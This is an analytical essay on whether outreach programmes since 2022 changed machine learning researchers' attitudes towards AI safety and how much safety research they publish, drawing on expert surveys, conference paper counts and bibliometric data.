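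A benchmark can still have value despite a high correlation, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the cause. But the correlation suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. It doesn't prove that a particular safety method has a capabilities externality. Testing for that would mean measuring a model's capabilities before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers often start with such careful comparisons, then drop them once a benchmark becomes popular.

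The correlations might also be high because the developers with the best models spend the most on safety training. The team partly ruled this out by testing base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The correlation was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench. But with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6, so some benchmarks cannot be clearly classified as "low" or "high".

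Ren and colleagues also left out trojans, anomaly detection and transparency because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks's programmes had promoted trojans and anomaly detection, so the study does not show whether those programmes produced distinct safety research or capabilities work under a new label.

Roytburg and Miller later cited the study as a criticism of treating alignment as something a benchmark can verify. Transformer later used "safety-washing" to describe company leaders who warn of catastrophe, then offer their own safety research as a reason to let them build the technology. Neither repeated the test. The study covered models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues expected the correlations to change as training methods did, so someone would need to rerun the test before applying its figures to current systems.

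They suggested three reasons why people relabel capabilities work as safety research. Readers assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants. All three become stronger as safety gains prestige and money, so a successful campaign to change the field's norms would also increase the temptation to relabel. The NSF programme offered some protection by requiring applicants to do more than improve accuracy and efficiency. Nobody has counted how many authors relabel their work, and the finding about half of the benchmarks is not an estimate of that number.

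### Does advocacy provoke resistance?

Outreach can also put people off. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to that felt towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Some organisers had similar worries. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes newcomers who accept the conclusions despite being confused by the arguments. It also warns that advocates who cannot anticipate common objections will persuade few machine learning researchers.

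Evidence about the public is of limited help in judging whether safety messages could backfire among researchers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argued that campaigns about extinction had not led to sustained public action, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. But a message can fail to move people without turning them against its cause. Researchers may also react differently, since a warning about AI is partly a criticism of their own work.

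Any resistance does not seem to have been overwhelming. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. But this evidence covers only people whom the subject attracted, so it would miss a professor who decided after one bad conversation to mark down safety papers. Gates's follow-up email could not detect such a reaction either, because it had no question about which way people's beliefs had changed.

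To test whether talk of extinction backfires, conference organisers could randomly assign authors to read about extinction, failures in existing systems or an unrelated subject, then ask them some weeks later to review the same safety paper. If those who had read about extinction gave it lower scores than the others did, advocates would have good reason to change how they introduce the subject.

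## Did researchers' attitudes change after 2022?

Machine learning researchers' support for safety research grew a great deal between 2016 and 2022. It hardly changed over the following year, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT, two open letters warned of the dangers of AI, and CAIS held its first workshop and competition at NeurIPS.

### Support for safety research from 2016 to 2023

The best evidence comes from the ESPAI question about how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it does now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the 2022 and 2023 answers with those from 2016. The table adds the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who asked a similar question but defined safety differently.

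| When researchers answered | Survey | Answers | Wanted a higher priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI | 167 | 49% |
| September–October 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | up to 524 | 68% |
| June–August 2022 | ESPAI | 263 | 68% |
| October 2023 | ESPAI | 1,329 | 70% |

The survey's first write-up gives the 2022 figure as 69%, probably because of rounding. With samples of these sizes, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points between 2016 and 2022, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly not due to chance alone. Between 2022 and 2023, chance could produce a difference of about six points, which could easily account for the two-point rise.

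This growth came too early for the 2022 programmes to have caused it, and if the 2019 question is at all comparable, most of the growth had happened by 2019.

Support for safety research was about as strong in 2023 as in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 34% of researchers wanted it to have "much more" priority, compared with 33% the year before. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example of safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and it made no difference to their answers. Specialists in AI safety and bias disagree about whether work on bias counts as safety research, but this does not seem to affect the typical researcher's support.

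The survey question's wording makes a steady figure hard to interpret, because respondents compared the priority they wanted safety to have with the priority it had at the time. Suppose safety research received 1% of the money for AI research in 2022 and 2% in 2023. A researcher who thought it deserved 1.5% would have asked for more in 2022 and less in 2023 without changing their mind. Safety probably gained money and attention that year, so a constant 70% could hide a modest rise in how much priority researchers thought it deserved.

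### Did researchers become less worried?

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad effect was 5%, the same as in the 2022 survey. But the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

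A drop of ten points is about twice what chance would explain. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only two conferences in the 2022 survey, held very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider choice of conferences is not the reason for the drop. Some researchers may have found ChatGPT reassuring once they had used it.

Another possible explanation is that more people finished the survey. In 2022 about a quarter of respondents quit before the end, and only 559 of 738 answered this question. In 2023, 2,704 of 2,778 answered it. If many of those who quit in 2022 were sceptics, the 2022 figure was too high. If none of those who quit would have put the chance at 10% or more, the true share in 2022 was 36% and worry did not fall at all. That is unlikely, but even if sceptics were only somewhat more likely to quit, this would account for part of the drop.

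Answers to the questions that mentioned extinction directly show less sign of a fall. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The typical estimate has therefore moved between 2% and 5% since 2016, with no clear direction.

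Senior researchers matter most for a profession's norms, but those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond to the survey as authors in general. Among those who did respond, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same as the 58% among all respondents. The share was 48% among respondents with at least twenty years in their field.

Opinions about Stuart Russell's argument for alignment research changed in conflicting ways between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who thought the problem he described was less valuable to work on today than other problems in AI fell from 40% to 30%, but the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field also fell, from 21% to 13%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, assuming that about as many people answered these questions in 2022 as answered the one about safety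 research.

Perhaps alignment had become a more ordinary subject, which fewer people considered either momentous or premature. Hendrycks had hoped for something like this when he presented safety as a set of technical problems. But this interpretation rests on changes in two answers over one year, and the difference in how many people finished the survey could have affected those answers too.

### Surveys from 2024 and 2025

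AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and its blog index does not list them. The latest figures in the series therefore appear to be from 2023. Later surveys used different questions and covered different groups of people.

The largest of these is the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who invited 99,516 authors and collected answers from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They published first results in 2025 and a further analysis in March 2026. The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the questionnaire, or about 4% counting only those whose answers the team analysed.

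AI Impacts compares the 4% response rate of O'Donovan's survey with ESPAI's 15%, but this is unfair because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one ESPAI question. If we count only people who reached the end, the rates were 5.3% for O'Donovan's survey and 14% for ESPAI. ESPAI's rate was still much higher, probably in part because its organisers paid $50 per person, while O'Donovan's team paid nothing.

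O'Donovan and colleagues used narrow categories, which split similar concerns into small groups. Besides the 3% who named existential risk as their greatest worry and the 4% who named alignment or control, 2% wrote about advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1% about people losing their power to act. If no answer fell into two of these categories, the five total about 12%, close to the 11% for malicious use alone.

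Two thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects in the world, which INSAG would have considered a good start. But when the same researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, overuse or careless use by other people. Researchers writing NeurIPS impact statements had also tended to place the problem outside their own control.

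*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported a much smaller survey of 111 people. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety. About 10% of those invited took part. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Yet 43% said that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

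Awareness of alignment may have changed more than opinions about it. In early 2022, only 41% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. Among the academics in Field's survey, 70% knew at least a little about the alignment problem, which is a stricter test than having heard of it. The samples are small, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer Field's survey, but the difference is large. ChatGPT is a likely cause, since OpenAI used a method from alignment research to make it, and millions of people then discussed how well it behaved.

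O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise two surveys from 2025. In one, by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% of 475 respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, though this wording makes it hard to choose AGI. In the other, Bao and colleagues classified 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

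ESPAI's respondents had similarly mixed views. In 2023, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. A campaign that treats researchers as either worried or complacent will be wrong about many of them.

### How 5% and 3% can both be true

The 3% in O'Donovan's survey is compatible with ESPAI's median of 5%, because researchers can take a risk seriously and still worry more about harms they consider certain, as ESPAI's respondents did.

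In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose makers had set its goals wrongly came seventh when ranked by how many people chose "extreme concern". The same respondents gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, so the low ranking in O'Donovan's survey does not refute the ESPAI estimate.

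Researchers' worries also vary with their beliefs about AGI. In O'Donovan's survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the others, who were much more likely to worry about hype. Someone who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to worry about controlling it, so progress in AI could change these answers without any outreach.

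### Signs of a shift in 2026

Opinion may have shifted considerably since the 2023 ESPAI, in which only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems.

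The questions differ, so the gap between 35% and more than half doesn't measure how much attitudes changed. It is easier to support slowing a few companies' most advanced projects than slowing AI as a whole, which might include one's own research. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if researchers had become more cautious.

Other evidence from 2026 comes from people selected for their prominence or expertise. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) described leading figures endorsing such a warning in September. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 272 international experts on which risks deserve priority. Neither group is representative of the thousands of people who publish at NeurIPS. If those people have become more worried since 2023,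 three years of AI progress are a more obvious cause than courses held in 2022.

### ChatGPT, the open letters and the programmes

Much bigger events than the programmes could also explain a change in attitudes. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In May, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

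Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed the CAIS statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google at the beginning of the same month, May 2023, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

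Nearly every machine learning researcher must have heard of ChatGPT and the warnings from the field's most famous members, whereas the 2022 conference programmes reached about 1,100 people at most. Yet in October 2023, after all these events, support for safety research was only about two points higher than in 2022. If they didn't raise support much, a workshop is unlikely to have done so.

The survey did detect a large change in respondents' forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, far more than chance would explain. So the events of that year seem to have changed researchers' views about when powerful AI would arrive much more than their views about what society should do about it.

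Researchers do not seem to have split into hostile camps whose changes in opinion cancelled out. Some may have followed Hinton and others Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and, as Field notes, put the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. But if the profession had split this way, more people should have taken extreme positions in 2023. Instead, only 8% wanted safety research to have less priority, slightly below the 2022 share, and fewer people gave high probabilities to disaster.

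The open letters are also hard to separate from the programmes, because CAIS was responsible for both the extinction statement and the NeurIPS workshop. If the statement changed researchers' minds, supporters of field-building can claim some of the credit, but this would not show that courses, competitions and interesting problems had worked. The statement was a public appeal by famous people, and it opened with extinction, which Hendrycks's 2021 agenda had avoided doing.

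### How large an effect would anyone have noticed?

The surveys could not have detected the programmes' effect even if it was quite large for the people they reached. Suppose there were 20,000 authors, about as many as AI Impacts emailed in 2023, and the programmes reached 1,000 of them. Suppose also that half of those 1,000 came to want a higher priority for safety research when they had not wanted it before. The share of all authors who wanted it would rise by

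(1,000 ÷ 20,000) × ½ = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The margin of error for the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 263 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,329) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points.

The observed rise was two points, so the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of four points to a rise of eight. That range includes both an effect of 2.5 points and no effect.

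The example overstates the effect the programmes could have had. In 2022, about 68% of researchers already wanted safety to have a higher priority, so at most 320 of the 1,000 could have switched to that view, which would have raised the average by 1.6 points. People who choose to attend a safety workshop are also more likely than others to have already held the view.

A bigger survey would not solve the problem. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.5 points, the organisers would need more than 5,000 answers in each survey. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, they would have to invite more than 33,000 authors, but in 2023 they could find email addresses for only 20,066.

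Supporters could reply that culture change spreads as people influence their colleagues. If each of the 500 converts persuaded two more researchers, the average would rise by 7.5 points, and comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys would detect a change that large about two-thirds of the time. But the second survey took place only ten months after the NeurIPS workshop. Doctoral students who attended would hardly have had time to influence anyone, let alone become professors, so the 2023 results are a poor test of Hendrycks's long-term argument.

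### Studies that could have found an effect

To measure a programme's effect, evaluators need to compare people it reached with similar people it did not. The 2023 ESPAI allows a very rough version of this comparison. CAIS concentrated its conference programmes on NeurIPS, so if they had a large influence, NeurIPS authors should have answered differently from authors at conferences without such programmes. Grace and colleagues found no notable differences between their two original conferences, one of which was NeurIPS, and the venues they added. But most NeurIPS authors had nothing to do with the programmes, so an effect on participants would again have been too diluted to detect.

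A before-and-after survey avoids diluting an event's effect because it questions only the people who take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard event, and one of its questions repeated the wording of the CAIS statement. Evaluators who use the same wording can compare their participants with other groups. For example, about 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey did. The method's weakness is that attendees choose to go, and their answers on the day may not last.

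Field came closer to a proper experiment by randomly assigning participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading.

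Those who read the texts became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The result still casts some doubt on Field's suggestion that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But knowing the term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

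A larger experiment could have tested the programmes themselves. CAIS could have drawn two random groups of 2,400 authors and offered to pay one group to attend its workshop. A year later, an unconnected organisation could have asked both groups whether Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, without mentioning the workshop. Only 31% of researchers thought so in 2023, which leaves plenty of room for an increase.

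If 20% of the invited group attended and half of those changed their answer to yes, the share saying yes would be ten points higher in the invited group than in the uninvited group. With a response rate of 15%, about 360 people in each group would reply, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluators would have to compare everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, with everyone not invited, because people who accept an invitation are probably already keener on safety.

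This experiment would miss some of the influence researchers have on each other, which matters most for a culture. If people who attended the workshop persuaded colleagues in the comparison group, the two groups would become more alike and the workshop would appear less effective than it was. Evaluators could reduce this problem by inviting whole research groups at random instead of individuals, then questioning everyone in them, including those who did not attend. They could also question the same people for several years. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so it cannot distinguish researchers who changed their minds from newcomers who arrived with different views.

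## Did researchers' work change after 2022?

Machine learning researchers' support for safety research hardly rose between 2022 and 2023, but soon afterwards they began to publish much more of it. The share of papers at the three main conferences that were about AI safety grew from about 1% in 2022 to about 8% in 2026. The arrival of capable language models probably explains more of this growth than a change in attitudes.

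### Safety papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted from 2019 to the middle of 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

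| Conference year | Safety's share | Number on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold, while the total number of papers rose about two and a half times. But there were so few safety papers in 2022 that the increase in other papers was still more than nine times as large as the increase in safety papers.

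Hendrycks wanted over a third of the community to work on safety, and 8.3% is about a quarter of that. The share has lately risen by about two percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach a third in about twelve years. If it kept growing by 36% a year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would take four or five years. Counting papers is also an imperfect way to measure how many people work on safety, since someone who writes one safety paper and five others has hardly moved into the field.

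The growth may look larger than it was, because the classifier apparently missed most of the older safety work. Hendrycks counted about 2% of NeurIPS papers as safety research in 2021, whereas the classifier found 0.7% across the three conferences. His agenda also listed defending systems against deliberate attack among the ten most researched topics, yet the classifier found only 31 safety papers of any kind that year, so it must have put most research on such attacks in other classes. The team's safety class covers "frontier & misalignment", and a definition built around the most advanced models will match few papers from before those models existed. This can't explain all of the growth, because the share also rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, when researchers had capable language models to study throughout.

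### How much depends on the definition?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts far more kinds of research and includes work from well beyond the main conferences. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers any research focused on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions", including work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment. It normally leaves out research agendas, so Hendrycks's agenda would probably not count. Analysts labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO built a classifier to imitate their judgements and ran it on English-language AI articles.

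ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number had grown by 315%, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research. AI research as a whole had itself more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that there were about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2% of AI research.

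The latest data run to 2024. The table compares growth in AI safety articles with growth in all AI articles. The safety figures come from ETO's *AI safety* page, and ETO reports the figures for all AI articles separately. The last column shows one total divided by the other.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
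|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five countries. Over the five years, its share of AI research rose by only about a quarter in the United States and roughly doubled in China, from a low base. The growth in China is somewhat encouraging for Hendrycks and his co-author, who had wanted to involve Chinese researchers, although ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

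The latest data imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, or 3% of AI research. By comparison, AI for medicine made up about 10% of AI research between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The increase in safety's share from 2% to 3% may not be real. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in ETO's first count to 30% in the second and 21% in the third, even though consecutive counts have five of their six years in common. A change that large suggests that ETO's underlying data changed, so comparing its releases is a poor way to measure trends.

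The definition of safety research matters just as much within a single conference. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), a personal blog's tally of 5,410 posters, found that 17.6% concerned safety, alignment or jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). A overlapping category, language model papers that dealt directly with safety, jailbreaks or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, had 225 posters, or 4.2%. Robustness appeared in 28.1%, so under a generous reading of Hendrycks's agenda, close to a third of the posters were already safety research. But researchers describe many kinds of methods as robust, and many of these papers would exist even if nobody worried about safety.

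### What the new papers are about

Almost half of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count are about interpretability (657) or alignment training (457). People in the field dispute how much either area contributes to safety. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided, and training a model on human preferences also makes it more capable. Excluding both areas lowers safety's share of all papers since 2019 from 4.2% to 2.2%.

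These conferences still publish few papers on the dangers that most worried the organisers of the 2022 programmes. The team found 34 papers in eight years on models that scheme or deceive, and nine on control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. The count omits blog posts, reports and workshops, where much of this research appears. Even so, the safety research at the main conferences is mostly the kind closest to ordinary machine learning, as Hendrycks and his co-author had feared.

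### How many people work on safety?

The number of specialists has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. Organisations that focus on AI safety employed about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Another 100 people did policy and other non-technical work in 2022, and 500 did in 2025.

These figures are rough. The 2025 estimate relies on web searches for organisations and on their online staff pages. It misses many Chinese groups, as well as professors who work on safety outside safety organisations. It counted 10 people at one university centre, where a member thought 18 was closer. Still, other estimates are of a similar size. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

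Far more people have written at least one safety paper than work as technical specialists in the subject. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written safety or ethics papers for twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. If even a quarter had written about safety, that group would outnumber the technical specialists by about eight to one. Most people who write safety papers must therefore be students, co-authors and researchers with other main interests.

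Hendrycks had hoped to reach researchers who don't specialise in safety, but growth in safety research that depends on them could reverse quickly. Unlike a specialist organisation, a doctoral student who wrote one paper on jailbreaks may have moved on to the next popular topic by next year.

### Tracks, workshops and new conferences

In 2021 Hendrycks left AGI out of his agenda because he thought the subject would put academics off. Four years later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) invited papers on how to control superintelligence for a special track on alignment at its 2026 conference. In the call for papers, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to present these problems as "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Reviewers in the track judge whether a paper addresses a problem central to safe AI and whether it engages with earlier work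 on alignment.

AAAI's alignment track is small compared with the rest of the conference. AAAI (2026) reported 30,948 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Nearly 29,000 went to the main track (AAAI 2026 proceedings), leaving roughly 2,000 for all other tracks, including alignment. Alignment papers fill one of the 48 issues of the proceedings, while computer vision papers fill 13. AAAI has kept the alignment track for its 2027 conference.

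AAAI's special track on alignment gives safety researchers a recognised place to publish and reviewers who know the subject. But AAAI does not move papers between that track and the main one, so main-track authors never have to meet the alignment criteria. The special track may therefore leave other researchers' standards unchanged.

ICLR lets authors file a paper under "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". The category is broad, and one 2026 submission in it was about training a shared model without pooling users' private data. Submissions to such a category are therefore weak evidence of researchers' interest in the dangers of AI.

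Safety has also become a regular workshop subject since CAIS held a safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022. ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions to its main track (ICML, 2026), chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals a year earlier, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). Five of the 44, or about 11%, have safety, alignment, interpretability or governance in their titles, which is slightly above safety's share of papers. At least 60 of the proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles, so organisers were at least as interested in the latest products.

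Informal gatherings have continued too. Tamirisa and Bharathi report in *ML Safety Social* that such events at the three main conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew between 150 and 300 people. Researchers can also meet at events devoted to safety, such as the third Technical AI Safety Conference, which AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists as a free one-day meeting in Oxford in May 2026. The same month, Singapore held its second international exchange on safety research, which produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

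Universities' hiring and teaching are harder to judge than their publications. By ETO's broad definition, Carnegie Mellon University produced 646 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, Tsinghua 588 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 452. Professors who work on safety now lead research groups at several major universities, including New York University and Peking University, and academics chaired AAAI's alignment track. These examples show that a professor can have a career in safety, but it would be better evidence of a change in the profession if departments set out to hire for it or expected ordinary machine learning students to learn it, which the examples don't establish. Safety organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, so universities may have trouble expanding their teaching even if they want to.

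### Has risk evaluation become a habit?

In a field with a strong safety culture, researchers presenting a new language model would report what harm it could do, much as they now report its accuracy. Conference papers suggest that machine learning has not reached that point. The LessWrong count includes only 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, with practically none in the early years.

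PIRA Blog found that 44.5% of language model papers at ICLR 2026 involved evaluation or benchmarks, but only 10% dealt directly with safety, jailbreaks or attempts to make a model misbehave. Measuring how models might do harm is still much less common than measuring what they can do. Counts like these would miss a short safety test in an appendix, however, so safety testing may be somewhat more common than they suggest.

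A safety case, a newer practice taken from safety engineering, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies on the subject and found a sharp increase from 2024 onwards. This is better evidence that researchers are interested in safety cases than that they routinely make them, because writing about safety cases is easier than making one for a real system.

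Companies have gone further than conference authors in reporting risks. The format they use began in 2018, when the researchers Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" describing a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a much longer "system card", which covered dangerous chemistry and whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

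Researchers devised the format, companies extended it to catastrophic risks, and legislators later required some developers to do evaluations. Machine learning researchers often ran the companies' tests, and they may have brought professional norms to the work. But researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS face no similar expectation, apart from a checklist that allows them to answer "no".

### Attitudes, money or language models?

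Changed attitudes probably did not directly cause the growth in safety papers, because the two did not rise together. Support for safety research rose by about twenty percentage points between 2016 and 2022, yet safety still made up only 1% of papers in 2022. The share then grew eightfold, starting when support was barely changing. Attitudes may still have mattered indirectly. By 2022 more than two thirds of researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, so many of them may have been willing to work on it once they had a suitable problem.

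Money and jobs would explain the growth in safety papers by people whom safety organisations and funders support, but that is a small part of the total growth. The LessWrong team searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of these organisations, programmes and funders. It found them in five of nine papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954 in 2026. Without the linked papers, safety's share in 2026 would still be about 7%. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would change this result very little. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 also removed a major source of money, yet the number of safety papers rose faster than ever over the next two years.

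The list of funders probably leaves out a good deal of relevant money, because ordinary university grants and company salaries can pay for safety research without any involvement from a safety organisation. By ETO's broad definition, safety made up about 7% of Microsoft's AI articles and 9% of IBM's, compared with 4.5% for the United States as a whole. The companies' shares may be higher partly because they have more reason to keep a new capability secret than a safety method. Researchers also had a career incentive to work on safety, because the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, according to ETO.

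Of the possible explanations, language models best fit the timing of the change. Conference papers take months to write and review, so the 2024 conferences were the first for which most authors could have started their projects after ChatGPT's release. That year, safety's share nearly tripled, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The topics also changed. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on deception and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Deep learning may have had a similar effect earlier, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that its spread partly explains the growth in safety publications since 2016.

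Language models probably attracted people who had never worked on safety because anyone with a laptop can find a jailbreak, measure how often it works and test a defence, without holding any particular view about future AI. Several of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had wanted examples of danger in existing systems, or technical problems that suited their skills, and ChatGPT and its rivals provided both. This fits Hendrycks's emphasis on good problems, although companies' products supplied far more of them than prizes and workshops did.

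The growth of language models may not fully explain the growth in safety research, though. The yearly number of articles about language models grew about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO, while the number of safety papers at the main conferences grew about fortyfold. The two figures come from different collections of papers, and the second starts from only nine papers. A better test would measure the share of language model papers each year that were about safety. If that share stayed the same, safety research grew because language model research did. If it rose, researchers were increasingly choosing safety over other work on the same models, and the reason would have to be attitudes, money or the needs of companies. The LessWrong team has published its data and code, so someone could run this test fairly easily.

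## Can a safety culture hold up against commercial pressure?

Machine learning researchers write far more about safety than they did in 2022, but a few companies build the most powerful systems, and their executives decide what to train and when to release it. If competition drives those decisions, a company whose researchers worry about safety will behave much like any other. Critics of Hendrycks's plan can therefore accept that the profession has changed and still doubt that the change makes anyone safer.

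### Why a careful company might rush

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game theory problem in which each side has a reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Suppose two companies have each finished a new model and can either test it for three months or release it at once. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

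| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 2 |
| Company releases at once | 15 | 5 |

The company earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both release without testing and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. The staff and chief executives of both companies might sincerely prefer to test, in which case a survey would find excellent attitudes to safety even though both companies were releasing untested models.

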